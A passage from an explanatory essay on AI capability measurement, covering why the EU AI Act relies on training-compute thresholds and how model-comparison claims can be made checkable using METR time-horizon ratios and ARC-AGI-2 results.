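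Compute suits this purpose because developers plan it in advance and can count it during training. A benchmark score is available only afterwards. It also depends on which test an official chooses and how hard the developer tries to bring out the model's abilities. A developer who wants to stay under a limit has a reason not to try. Compute also adds across the stages of training, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting one run into two.

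Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A third of the compute is a clear amount, but officials would have no way to apply a rule about a third of the capability.

For the threshold to work, compute only has to track capability loosely. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations is not twice as capable or dangerous as one at the threshold, and the Act does not treat it as if it were. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold lacks the relevant capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below it. The Commission can also change the threshold as training methods improve.

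### A multiple that can be checked

Anyone stating a multiple for a model can do as well as the Act by naming the quantity, tasks, conditions and level of reliability. METR's figures show how much each of the last three can change the result, even when the quantity stays the same.

| What changes | Models compared | Ratio of horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks: old suite or new suite | GPT-5 and the March 2023 version of GPT-4 | 26 or 61 |
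| Conditions: old or new software for running the agents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 | 1.3 or 2.1 |
| Reliability: 50% or 80% success | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.45 or about 1.4 |

Some of these differences are noise, which is a reason to give a range as well. In January 2026, METR estimated the error in a single horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually easy or hard task tends to affect both. Adjustments can also affect both models. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, and adjustments in that range would change the ratio between two models by at most 15%.

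Readers could check Google's claim if Google said that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 2.5 times as large a share of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as Gemini 3 Pro (77.1% against 31.1%), and gave the number of attempts allowed and the computing budget for each puzzle. The claim about Opus 4.6 needs more detail. On METR's 228 software tasks, with METR's tools and six runs per task, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is about 2.5 times that of Opus 4.5, and the data are compatible with a ratio anywhere from little more than 1 to more than 10. Musk's claim can't be made checkable until someone says what grew tenfold. Without the number, customers would still have learned that xAI considered Grok 3 much better than Grok 2.
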